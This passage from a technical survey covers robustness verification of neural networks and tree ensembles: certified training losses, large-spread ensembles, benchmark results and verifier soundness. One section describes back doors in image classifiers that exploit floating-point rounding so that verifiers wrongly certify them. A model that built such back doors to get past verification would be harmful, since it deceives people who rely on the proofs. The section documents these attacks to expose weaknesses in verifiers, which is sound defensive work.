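With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5, the adversary can cross every threshold at once, and the margin falls to −4. The verifier finds the worst value of each feature and adds up the results, which is fast for any number of stumps. With an ℓ0 limit, the verifier picks the features with the largest drops. An ℓ1 limit of 0.55 restricts the total change across features, so the adversary can cross the thresholds for x1 and x2 together, or for x3 alone, and either way the margin stays at 1. Choosing the best combination within such a limit is the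 knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. Devos and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Wang and others as proof that the complexity class can depend on the norm for some models.

They also argue that ℓ∞ is popular partly because it is the easiest norm to verify, since the features don't interact, and that it often fails to match what people would consider a small change. This problem is worse for tables of personal or financial data. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025, *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*) converted categories to numbers before measuring distances, and acknowledge that this distorts the distances. If three kinds of job are numbered 1, 2 and 3, changing from the first to the third counts as twice as large a change as changing from the first to the second, so how meaningful a proof is for such a model depends on the numbering.

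### Speed today, and a comparison with networks

The mixed-integer encoding from 2015 is still in use. Gerlach and colleagues ran it with SCIP, an open-source solver, on six tabular datasets and eight training methods, with one processor core per run. Verifying a model on its test set took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds. The larger datasets had 10,000 samples, a fifth of them for testing, so verification on those datasets took at most about half a second per input on average.

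In a separate experiment with random forests of 5 to 125 trees and depths of 3 to 9, verification time grew exponentially, or at least as a high power, with both depth and number of trees. Boosted models were about ten times faster to verify than most random forests. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani found a similar difference with VoTE, and counted fewer possible combinations of leaves in boosted models than in forests of the same size. Gerlach and colleagues caution that their training methods also produced different depths and numbers of trees, so they can't separate the effect of model size from that of the training method.

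Gerlach and colleagues state that exact verification is generally feasible for decision tree models but not for state-of-the-art neural networks. This is a fair description of the models people use, but it is weak evidence about models that do the same job, because most of the ensembles in these experiments handle tables with a few dozen features, while the largest networks process images or text. The advantage of trees is less clear on MNIST. The exact solver took 367 seconds per image for the 200-tree model above, while Tjeng and colleagues needed 3.5 seconds for a network with 4,804 ReLUs that had been trained for provable bounds. These times aren't directly comparable, since finding the exact radius is harder than testing one value of ε. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani noted in 2019 that no established benchmark compared different kinds of model on both accuracy and formal verification.

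Trees have a structural advantage over deep networks for approximate bounds, because every tree reads the original input and errors don't build up from layer to layer. The bounds are loose only because they include combinations of leaves that can't occur together, and merging or splitting removes this looseness completely. In the nine-dataset comparison, the radius proved by the clique method was at worst 1.5 times smaller than the exact one. For Salman and colleagues' MNIST networks, the radii proved by relaxations were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the distances to counterexamples found by PGD, which may not have been the nearest.

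## Training networks and trees so that they can be verified

The verifiers in the earlier sections take a trained model as it is. Training can also make a model easier to verify, though this usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. Networks are trained this way by including provable bounds in the loss, while training for tree ensembles can restrict the values that thresholds can take.

### Why adversarial training does not help the verifier

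Adversarial training runs an attack such as PGD on each training image and minimises the loss at the altered image. The resulting networks resist attacks well, but verifiers can prove very little about them. For example, the network from Melis and colleagues in the first section withstood AutoAttack on 42% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, but the verifier could not prove robustness on any of the ten images it tried. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, ran a similar check on the first 500 test images of three datasets, including CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs. The check used two radii for CIFAR-10 and allowed up to ten minutes per image.

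| Dataset and radius | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Correct and proved robust |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41.62% | 0% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 34.17% | 17.4% |
| ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | 25.34% | 0% |

The small network from the first section shows how this can happen. Let c be the weight of x2 in its first layer, so that z1 = x1 + c·x2 and z2 = x1 − c·x2. The original network has c = 1. For every c between 0 and 1, the smallest margin in the square of radius 1 is 0.5, so adversarial training does not favor any of these values. The provable bounds do depend on c. Interval bounds guarantee a margin of at least 0.5 − 2c, which is positive only if c is below 0.25, while linear bounds guarantee at least 0.5 − c, which is positive only if c is below 0.5.

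Training with a loss that includes one of these bounds will reduce c until the proof succeeds. But the network then responds less to x2, which may be needed to tell the classes apart.

### The training losses

Cross-entropy, the usual loss, depends only on margins. With two classes and margin μ it equals log(1 + e^(−μ)), and with more classes the sum inside the logarithm has one such exponential for each incorrect class. Ideally, robust training would minimise the highest loss in the perturbation set, but finding the point where it occurs for every image is as hard as exact verification. Adversarial training instead uses the loss at a point found by an attack, which is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Certified training in its original form computes an upper bound on the worst-case loss from proven lower bounds on the margins.

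The main certified training losses differ in how they combine attacks and bounds:

- IBP uses interval bounds for the whole network. Early versions needed hundreds of epochs (passes through the training data) in which the radius rose slowly to its final value, while the loss moved from clean images to the bound. Better starting weights and an extra penalty later shortened this schedule.
- CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden layers and backward linear bounds for the output. It can shift gradually to plain intervals during training.
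- SABR first runs an attack, then draws a small box of radius τ·ε around the point it found, moving the box if necessary to keep it inside the perturbation set. It computes interval bounds for this box only.
- MTL-IBP adds the two kinds of loss together, as λ·(IBP loss) + (1 − λ)·(adversarial loss), with λ between 0 and 1.

The table gives each loss for the original small network at radius 1, assuming that the attack finds the worst corner, (1, 1).

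| Loss | Margin used | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.5 | 0.079 |
| Adversarial (here the true worst case) | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| SABR, τ = 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.644 |
| MTL-IBP, λ = 0.2 | 0.5 and −1.5 | 0.720 |
| CROWN-IBP | −0.5 | 0.974 |
| IBP | −1.5 | 1.701 |

SABR's margin on this network is 0.5 − 2τ, so τ moves the loss smoothly from the adversarial value to the IBP value. In MTL-IBP, λ does the same. De Palma and others call such losses expressive because adjusting one parameter covers the whole range between the adversarial loss and the IBP loss.

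### Unsound losses and sound proofs

SABR and MTL-IBP do not give valid upper bounds on the worst-case loss. If the attack on the small network gets stuck at (−0.5, 0.2), where both neurons are inactive, SABR draws its box around the wrong point. It then computes a loss of 0.087, and MTL-IBP computes 0.403, both below the true worst case of 0.474.

The choice of training loss can't produce a false proof of robustness, because the loss only affects the network's weights. After training, a separate verifier bounds the network's outputs over the full perturbation set, and its bounds are valid for any weights. If the loss was poorly chosen, the verifier will prove fewer images robust.

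The verifier used after training can also be much stronger than the bounds used during training. Melis and colleagues try plain intervals first, then linear bounds with fixed and with optimised slopes, and finally branch and bound. A network therefore only has to be simple enough for branch and bound to finish in time, even if intervals alone can't verify it.

### Why loose intervals train better

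Tighter relaxations have mostly made worse training losses than intervals, even though they prove more about a fixed network. Melis and colleagues cite two explanations for this from earlier work.

Tighter relaxations can make the loss discontinuous and harder to optimise. For example, when a neuron's input ranges from −1 to 0.99, the usual CROWN rule for choosing the lower line of a ReLU picks slope 0, which gives a lower bound of 0 on the output. If a small weight change raises the upper limit to 1.01, the rule switches to slope 1 and the bound drops to −1. The interval bound is 0 in both cases. Gradient descent relies on small steps having small effects, and a jump like this gives it no useful direction.

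The other explanation is that interval training produces networks that intervals describe well. In the example with c, the linear bound is positive once c is below 0.5, but the interval bound is still negative for any c above 0.25. Interval training therefore keeps reducing c below 0.5, which leaves a network that every method can verify easily. Too much interval training removes parts of the network that it needs for accuracy, so recent losses combine intervals with an attack.

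The advantage of intervals is an experimental finding and may not last. De Palma cites recent work showing that networks trained with tighter relaxations can represent more functions, and attempts to smooth the loss so that training can use these relaxations.

### Learning from a robust teacher

In knowledge distillation, a student network learns to imitate a teacher network's outputs, either alongside the correct labels or instead of them. Two recent methods use distillation to recover some of the accuracy that certified training loses. The teacher is an adversarially trained network, which is accurate but hard to verify, and the student has the same architecture.

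AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, gives the teacher the clean image and the student the attacked one. Its loss is

(1 − λ)·KL(teacher on clean image, student on attacked image) + λ·(IBP loss),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of class probabilities is from another. The first term works like adversarial training, except that the teacher's probabilities replace the single correct label. An ordinary label always rewards a larger margin, because cross-entropy reaches zero only in the limit. A teacher that gives the correct class 70% and a rival 10% instead sets a target margin of log 7, or about 1.95. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother, though they don't test that explanation separately.

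In distillation, the student has to be trained on attacked images. When Melis and colleagues distilled a teacher at 8/255 on clean images alone and without the IBP term, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 42.48% to 0.52%, although clean accuracy rose.

De Palma's method, CC-Dist, trains the student to imitate the teacher's features, which are the outputs of its last hidden layer. It penalises the squared distance between the teacher's features and a mixture of the student's features on the attacked image and the interval bounds on those features. Over six training runs, adding this term at 2/255 on CIFAR-10 raised average clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. On TinyImageNet, clean accuracy rose from 41.31% to 43.86% and certified accuracy from 26.45% to 27.61%. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose by about one point, but certified accuracy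 did not change measurably.

The best weight λ on the bound varies greatly with the radius. AD-CERT uses λ = 0.5 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but 0.01 at 2/255 and 0.005 on TinyImageNet. On TinyImageNet, lowering λ raises clean accuracy and accuracy under attack throughout. Certified accuracy also rises at first, then falls sharply once λ is too small.

### Current accuracy

Almost all of this work uses the same seven-layer convolutional network, CNN-7. The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy. Melis and colleagues took the figures for IBP, SABR and the first MTL-IBP row from CTBench, a project that retuned older methods in a common library. The last two rows show models from a benchmark in the 2026 verification competition, as reported by Ladner and colleagues.

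| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 26.77% / 19.82% |
| SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 52.71% / 35.34% | 30.58% / 20.96% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 35.97% / 27.73% |
| CC-Dist | 81.55% / 64.60% | 55.13% / 35.52% | 43.78% / 27.88% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% | 40.06% / 28.19% |
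| MTL-IBP, competition model | 83.54% / 66.04% | 57.19% / 35.49% | 41.21% / 27.81% |
| MTL-IBP, wider competition model | 85.37% / 60.28% | 57.74% / 34.60% | 41.89% / 28.35% |

Melis and colleagues describe AD-CERT as the state of the art for certified accuracy among ReLU networks. That holds against the methods they compared, but some of the competition models have higher certified accuracy. At 2/255, the ordinary-width competition model beats AD-CERT by 4.3 points in clean accuracy and one point in certified accuracy, although it uses MTL-IBP, an older loss without a teacher. On TinyImageNet, the wider model is ahead on both measures, though by only 0.16 points in certified accuracy. At 8/255, AD-CERT leads by 0.35 points in certified accuracy but trails by 3.5 points in clean accuracy.

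At 8/255, the methods hardly differ in certified accuracy. AD-CERT gains 0.56 points over plain IBP, while MTL-IBP's certified accuracy varied by ±0.90 points when Melis and colleagues trained it three times with different random seeds. SortNet, at 40.39%, remains well ahead of all of them. At the smaller radii, the gains over IBP are too large to be explained by chance.

The gap between the two distillation methods, AD-CERT and CC-Dist, depends on who trained the CC-Dist network. Melis and colleagues used the same teacher and settings for both methods and measured 59.80% certified accuracy for CC-Dist at 2/255, 5.4 points below AD-CERT. De Palma's own CC-Dist network reached 64.60%, about half a point below AD-CERT. Melis and colleagues used settings chosen for AD-CERT, and they acknowledge that more tuning might help CC-Dist.

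### The cost of checking the result

Even networks trained for verification can take a long time to verify. Training AD-CERT for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took about seven hours on part of a data-centre graphics card, and certifying the test set took three days. At 8/255, where the bound has more weight in the loss, certification took about ten hours.

The six competition models show the same pattern. α,β-CROWN ran on 10,000 test images for each model, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 runs, or about 5%, and these timeouts alone took almost 35 days of running time.

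| Model | Timeouts, ordinary width | Timeouts, wider |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 6.58% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1.34% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 2.36% | 4.01% |

The timeouts make it unclear which CIFAR-10 model is more robust at 2/255. The wider model has the lower certified accuracy, 60.28%, but its true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.61%, depending on the undecided images. The ordinary model's true robust accuracy is between 66.04% and 72.62%. A better verifier could therefore reverse their order in certified accuracy.

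The competition turned these models into a benchmark called Challenging Certified Training, which has 60 instances, ten per model. For each model, α,β-CROWN took up to 10 seconds on two instances, 10 to 100 seconds on two, and 100 to 1,000 seconds on three, and it timed out on the other three. Earlier competition benchmarks often used older networks, while this one tests verifiers on networks close to the best that certified training can produce.

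### Comparing whole trade-offs

At all three settings in the accuracy table, AD-CERT has higher certified accuracy and CC-Dist has higher clean accuracy. Each method also has parameters, such as λ or τ, that can raise one kind of accuracy while lowering the other, so a single pair of accuracies is only one of the results a method can achieve.

Kaulen and colleagues therefore compared Pareto fronts. A configuration is on a method's Pareto front if no other configuration tried is at least as good on both measures and better on one. For each of four methods (IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP) and each dataset and radius, they ran three automated searches of 100 training runs. The searches varied the learning rate, schedule, training radius, attack settings and loss weights together. They used fast incomplete verifiers to guide the searches, then checked the best configurations with α,β-CROWN.

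Earlier papers had undertuned most methods. With better tuning, CROWN-IBP gained nearly six points of clean accuracy at 2/255 over the best published result, in part because later papers had dropped the gradual shift from the clean loss to the bound. Undertuning the older methods had made the newer ones look like a larger advance than they were.

At radius 8/255, all four methods contributed to the combined front. IBP and CROWN-IBP were best at higher clean accuracies, and SABR and MTL-IBP at higher certified accuracies, but all the differences were modest. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at this radius has stalled since the first IBP methods. At the smaller radii, they found that SABR and MTL-IBP improved on the older methods by more than earlier papers had shown, especially in clean accuracy. SABR was generally best for prioritizing clean accuracy, and MTL-IBP for prioritizing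 certified accuracy.

The study also found that researchers commonly choose settings by their results on the test set, which makes those results look better than they would on new images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main comparison so that their figures could be compared with earlier ones. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning, every front was worse. Some of the drop may come from having fewer images to train on, but published accuracies are probably somewhat too high.

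Comparing whole fronts takes a lot of computing, but a shorter time limit can reduce it. On CIFAR-10, cutting the verifier's limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left the fronts unchanged. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the shorter limit reduced total verification time from 1,311 hours to 208. Kaulen and colleagues argue that certified training should aim for networks that are quick to verify, instead of relying on ever longer time limits to prove a few more images robust.

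### Robust splits in decision trees

Trees have no gradients, so robust training has to change how the algorithm chooses each tree's tests. An ordinary algorithm tries many thresholds and keeps the one that best separates the classes. A robust one scores each threshold by its worst case, assuming that every training input within ε of the threshold can fall on whichever side makes the score worse.

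Suppose a feature has the values 0.10, 0.20 and 0.28 for three negative inputs and 0.32, 0.70 and 0.80 for three positive ones, with ε = 0.05. Ordinary training picks a threshold of 0.30, which classifies all six correctly, but an adversary can move both 0.28 and 0.32 across it, so the worst case is two errors. Robust training picks 0.50, which always misclassifies 0.32, but no input can cross it, so the worst case is one error.

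This kind of training can make a large difference, as it did for Chen and colleagues' MNIST model in the previous section. But the trained model is still an ordinary tree ensemble, so exact verification remains NP-hard in general.

### Large-spread ensembles

*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) avoids the hard part of verification by requiring the ensemble to be large-spread, which means that any two thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than 2ε apart. Thresholds within one tree can be arbitrarily close.

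In a large-spread ensemble, the interval of width 2ε within which an adversary can move a feature contains thresholds from at most one tree. Changes that affect different trees therefore involve different features and never conflict. In the two-tree example from the previous section, the thresholds were 0.3 and 0.6. With ε = 0.3, the ensemble is not large-spread, and the verifier had to account for the fact that the two worst leaves exclude each other. The ensemble becomes large-spread when ε is reduced to 0.1. From x = 0.4, the adversary can then reach tree A's threshold but not tree B's, and adding the worst reachable leaf of each tree gives the exact minimum, −1 + 2 = 1.

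For ensembles that decide by majority vote, with an odd number m of trees, verification takes three steps:

1. For each tree, find the smallest change that makes it vote for the wrong class, using the single-tree algorithm.
2. Sort these changes by size and take the (m + 1)/2 smallest, which is just enough to win the vote.
3. Combine them and compare the total size with ε.

This takes time proportional to N + m·log m, where N is the total number of nodes. The changes involve different features, so they are easy to combine. The ℓ∞ size of the combined change is the largest of the individual sizes, the ℓ1 size is their sum, and the ℓ2 size is the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose three of five trees can be fooled by changing one feature each, by 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, and the other two can't be fooled. The combined attack has size 0.04 in ℓ∞, 0.054 in ℓ2 and 0.09 in ℓ1. At ε =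 0.05, the ensemble is robust in the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms but not in ℓ∞.

The method works for every norm because each tree has one vote, so the adversary should always attack the trees that need the smallest changes. In a boosted ensemble, trees contribute different amounts, and a larger change may be worth making if it lowers the margin more. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) shows that large-spread boosted models can still be verified in polynomial time under the ℓ∞ norm, which limits the change to each feature separately. Norms such as ℓ1 and ℓ2 limit the combined change across features, which makes the problem NP-hard again. The three stumps in the previous section are an example. They test different features, so they are large-spread for any ε, but choosing which to attack under an ℓ1 limit is a knapsack problem.

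### Training a large-spread ensemble, and what it costs

It is hard to build a large-spread ensemble by training an ordinary random forest and keeping only trees whose thresholds are far enough apart. Choosing a large-spread subset of a given size is NP-hard. On the datasets that Calzavara and colleagues used, even two trees from an ordinary forest usually had thresholds too close together, because trees reuse the same thresholds on the most informative features.

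Their training algorithm therefore also moves thresholds. It trains several times as many trees as it needs and starts the ensemble with a random one. It repeatedly adds the tree with the fewest conflicting features and pushes conflicting thresholds apart by random amounts. If the conflicts remain after a set number of rounds, it discards the tree. For larger ensembles, it can divide the features into groups and train each part of the ensemble on a different group, so trees from different parts never conflict.

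The table compares ordinary and large-spread forests of 101 trees with depth up to 6, at the largest ℓ∞ radius tested for each dataset. All four tasks have two classes. The ranges arise because the verifier Silva could not settle some inputs within a second.

| Task | ε | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, large-spread | Certified, ordinary | Certified, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
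| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 0.015 | 99% | 99% | 62–72% | 94% |
| Fashion-MNIST, T-shirt or dress | 0.015 | 96% | 92% | 50–52% | 89% |
| Malware (REWEMA) | 0.015 | 98% | 88% | 78% | 88% |
| Web spam | 0.0006 | 94% | 85% | 81% | 82% |

The MNIST ensemble became much more robust with no measurable loss of accuracy. For web spam, the restriction lowered clean accuracy by nine points and raised certified accuracy by one, so it is worthwhile there only if fast verification is itself a goal. At a third of that radius, clean accuracy fell by only three points.

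A larger radius makes the condition harder to meet. If a feature ranges from 0 to 1, at most 34 trees can test it when ε is 0.015, and at most five when ε is 0.1. Large-spread ensembles therefore suit small radii and data with many useful features.

Verification was much faster for large-spread ensembles. On the MNIST task, the tool that Calzavara and colleagues built for these ensembles checked the whole test set in 129 seconds, using 0.03 GB of memory. Silva, running on the ordinary forest with a limit of one minute per image and 64 GB of memory, took about four hours and left 190 images unresolved. Even with ten minutes per image, it left 166 unresolved. Because the tools verified different models, these results compare two ways to obtain a verified classifier rather than the verifiers alone.

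## When a verifier's verdict can be wrong

A method can be sound on paper while the program that implements it sometimes calls a non-robust input robust. The errors come from three sources:

- Bugs: the program doesn't do what the method prescribes.
- Rounding inside the verifier: computers normally use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits. A lower bound on the margin that comes out slightly above zero may really lie below it.
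- Rounding in the deployed network: almost all verifiers reason about a network that computes with real numbers, but the network that people run rounds after nearly every operation. A correct proof about the real-number model can be false for the running program.

### Rounding inside the verifier

A verifier can keep its bounds safe by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. General-purpose optimisation solvers usually don't guarantee safe bounds, because they accept tiny violations of their constraints. In 2021, Zombori and others exploited this weakness with a network that caused numerical errors in a verifier's mixed-integer solver. The errors hid a back door, a planted behaviour that changes the network's predictions when triggered.

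Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) repeated this attack on a wider set of tools in *No Soundness in the Real World*. The attack fooled MIPVerify (the tool by Tjeng and colleagues), MN-BaB and RefinePoly, all of which use optimisation in some form. It did not fool DeepPoly, DeepZ or the 64-bit versions of β-CROWN.

### Why the running program is a different function

Standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic represents every whole number up to 2⁵³ exactly, but just above that it can store only every second one. Computing 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right therefore gives 0, because the computer rounds 2⁵³ + 1 back to 2⁵³. Reordering it as 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives the correct answer, 1. The result also depends on the precision, since 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic.

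A neuron may add up thousands of terms, and the order of addition depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. On parallel hardware, it can also vary between runs. A network file normally specifies the weights but not this order, so one file can correspond to many slightly different functions.

Rounding can also break properties that hold in exact arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias et al., 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, the activation function x/(1 + |x|), which should never decrease as x increases. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003.

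The yearly verification competition ran into the same problem. Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told participants that some inputs were valid counterexamples on one machine but caused no violation on another.

### What interval methods guarantee

Szász and colleagues proved when interval bounds are sure to contain the running program's result. Their proofs use plain sums of constants, which every network contains as a special case. With outward rounding, the interval always contains the exact real-number result. It also contains the program's result if the verifier adds the terms in the same order as the program, at the same precision. But if the program may add the terms in any order, for some sums the verifier's interval misses a value that the program can produce.

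A verifier's interval can miss a program's actual output if the two add the same numbers in different orders. For example, a verifier that computes 1 + 1 + 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ from left to right in double precision gets 2, then 2⁵³ + 2, then 2. Every step is exact, so its interval contains only 2. A program that computes 2⁵³ + 1 + 1 − 2⁵³ loses both ones to rounding and outputs 0. If the verifier also started with 2⁵³, outward rounding would give an interval from 0 to 4, which contains both results.

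Choosing a safe order of addition in advance is difficult. Szász and colleagues proved that adding the numbers from largest to smallest, by value or by absolute value, doesn't always give the lowest possible result. They suspect that finding an order that gives it is NP-hard. For such sums, DeepPoly and the CROWN methods reduce to interval arithmetic, so the same limit applies to them. Zonotope methods produce wider intervals but can still miss a possible output.

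### Back doors that depend on the computer

Szász and colleagues then built networks that exploit these limits. They took an MNIST network and added a neuron that computes a sum like the one above. In some computing environments the neuron's output triggers a back door, which lowers the network's accuracy from 98.11% to 0.11%. One such network failed on a graphics processor when it classified images one at a time in the PyTorch library, but worked normally on batches of ten.

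They gave these networks to eight verifiers in ten configurations, with 100 test images each. The verifiers were MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. A configuration passed a test if it proved none of the images robust.

| What triggers the back door | Configurations that passed |
|---|---|
| A precision other than the verifier's | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, where interval bounds in the default order reveal it | 10 of 10 |
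| Order of addition, where bounds reveal it in every order except the default | 4 of 10 |
| Order of addition, where bounds reveal it in very few orders | 0 of 10 |

No verifier passed every test. Only DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono passed the third test, and Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck because no theorem guarantees that they would pass. The last row is weaker evidence of practical danger than the others, because none of the eight environments they tried triggered that back door. An earlier attack by Jia and Rinard also exploited differences between the model and the program, but Szász and colleagues note that it worked only when the verifier and the deployed network used different precision.

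### How much rounding matters in ordinary networks

These networks were designed to fail, so they provide little evidence of how often rounding invalidates a proof for a network that nobody has tampered with. Murray tested this for Lipschitz certificates, using a certifier that Tobler and others had formally verified. The certifier computes in exact arithmetic, so it had no rounding errors, but the networks ran in 32-bit arithmetic.

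For naturally trained MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, Murray found false certificates only at ℓ2 radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the radii normally used for these networks, 0.141 to 0.3, an attack on the certified test images found none. The rounding errors were tiny, and most images had passed the check by a comfortable margin.

Murray then changed the MNIST network by adding a million to every value in its last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, the two changes almost cancel. But 32-bit floating-point numbers just below a million are 1/16 apart, so rounding removes most of the detail in the hidden values. The network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images at radius 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found an ordinary 8-bit image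 within the radius that the network classified differently. With the same change, Murray found 204 false certificates on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9% of those issued). The attack may have missed other false certificates.

Rounding is a small concern for someone who trains a network and certifies it with a conservative method, but a larger one for someone who receives the weights from a party they don't trust. Complete verifiers are also more exposed to rounding errors than Lipschitz certificates, because they can certify inputs that are barely robust, where a small error can change the prediction.

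### Testing verifiers against known answers

Bugs in verifiers are hard to detect on ordinary benchmarks because nobody knows the right answers. For example, the team that proposed the 2026 competition's vision transformer benchmark had removed most inputs for which a strong attack found a counterexample. One tool, ACT, reported all 200 remaining instances robust, while the competition's winner proved 123 of them robust. ACT may have been right every time, but a program that always output "robust" would have received the same score. The team warns that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers.

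The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark has known answers. It consists of 100 networks that encode 3-SAT formulas. According to Ladner and colleagues, half of the formulas have a solution, and only the networks that encode those formulas have a counterexample. Four tools solved all 100 instances in 2026. The benchmark tests logic more than image-like robustness, so a tool could do well on it and still have bugs elsewhere, such as in its convolution code.

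SoundnessBench hides counterexamples in trained networks (the planted points described in the first section). The α,β-CROWN team proposed the 2026 version, which has 60 instances on two networks. Their tool found valid counterexamples for 45 instances, and Vibecheck did so for 39. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches only with PGD, found none. If every tool had searched only with PGD, a false claim of robustness on these instances would have gone unnoticed.

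Troxell and colleagues took a different approach in VeriStress-GT, released in May 2026. It generates networks that are robust by construction, so any reported counterexample must be wrong. Apart from the corner, paired-neuron and exact-radius methods already described, it includes these constructions:

- Constant on the box: an input layer computes t + ReLU(a − x) + ReLU(x − b) for each coordinate. This equals t whenever x lies between a and b, so if the perturbation set lies inside those limits, whatever network follows receives a constant input.
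- Exclusive activations: neurons come in pairs such as ReLU(s + 0.1) and ReLU(0.1 − s). Either can be zero, but the larger is always at least 0.1. The correct class's score is the smallest of these pairwise maxima, and the other classes score 0.
- Contracting layers: each convolutional block shrinks the largest change by a factor λ < 1. After 20 blocks with λ = 0.8, little more than 1% of a change remains, which is too little to overcome the margin.
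- Attention: the construction limits how far the attention output can move, either by keeping the highest score in each row the highest or by giving one input token most of the weight.
- Polynomial networks: the original input lies just over ε from a known point on the decision boundary, and a separate check confirms that no other part of the boundary enters the perturbation set.

Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on 225 such instances, with ten minutes for each. The table shows how many instances each verifier proved robust, in total and for two of the constructions. Some totals are low because the tool doesn't support attention or polynomial networks.

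| Verifier | All 225 | Exact radius (31) | Exclusive activations (14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 19 | 13 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 27 | 6 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 19 | 14 |
| Marabou | 122 | 19 | 2 |
| nnenum | 105 | 24 | 0 |

Several verifiers also reported counterexamples that can't exist. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these errors to numerical tolerances, which let a tool accept a point that only nearly violates the property. Setting ε to 0.999 times the exact radius r* caused such errors in a number of tools. The reference answers for these instances come from a mixed-integer solver, which also has rounding errors, so they are slightly less certain than the answers for the other constructions.

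Troxell and colleagues found a more serious fault when they set ε above r*, so that a counterexample had to exist. One popular verifier reported some of these instances as robust because of a bug in how it handled properties joined by "or", the usual form of a robustness check with several rival classes. The developers have since fixed the bug.

### Which counterexamples count

Rounding also makes it hard to score a verification competition, because a counterexample close to the decision boundary may work on one computer and fail on another. In 2025 the organisers therefore computed the results twice, once with no tolerance and once with a small one. According to Wu, the two rankings differed only in the order of fifth and sixth place.

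Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by up to a fixed tolerance. A robust instance can become non-robust when the constraints are relaxed, so two tools could give opposite answers and both be counted as correct.

The 2026 rules treat inputs and outputs differently. The submitted input must lie in the perturbation set exactly. The organisers then run the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, and classify the result:

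- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct, and tools that reported the instance robust lose points.
- If the output misses a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool receives full points, but its answer can't be used against other tools.
- Otherwise, the counterexample is incorrect.

For example, the small network from the first section has an exact robust radius of 1.25, so at ε = 1.24999 it is robust, with a smallest margin of 0.00002. A tool that submits the corner (1.24999, 1.24999) as a counterexample still receives full points, because the output there is within the tolerance. A tool that proves the network robust also receives full points. A tool that submits (1.25, 1.25), where the margin is exactly 0, is wrong because the point lies outside the perturbation set. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run also rounds its results, so borderline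 cases may depend on which computer and software version the organisers choose.

### Incorrect results in the 2026 competition

Eight of the 13 tools received at least one penalty for an incorrect result or a missing counterexample in the main track.

| Tool | Penalties | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on safeNLP (sentence classifiers), the rest on 16 other benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
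| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP, 4 on three other benchmarks |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distribution shifts, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | image generation |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, Bright and n2v received none.

These counts combine false claims of robustness with reported violations that lacked a valid counterexample, an error that is much less dangerous to a user. Agate's developer says a last-minute bug corrupted the counterexamples that the tool wrote out. This is consistent with the ACAS Xu results, where Agate received 46 penalties and other tools found 47 genuine violations. The totals also depend on the choice of benchmarks, because safeNLP alone supplies almost a third of the instances.

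A tool with few penalties can still be unsound, because the organisers can normally penalise a false claim of robustness only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. For example, SobolBox samples inputs, optimises from the most promising ones, and reports an instance robust if the outputs it has seen stay within the safe range. Its developer openly calls these verdicts unsound, yet the competition credited SobolBox with 204 proofs and penalised it only twice. Most of the 204 answers may well be right, but the tool hasn't proved any of them.

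### Bounds that allow for rounding

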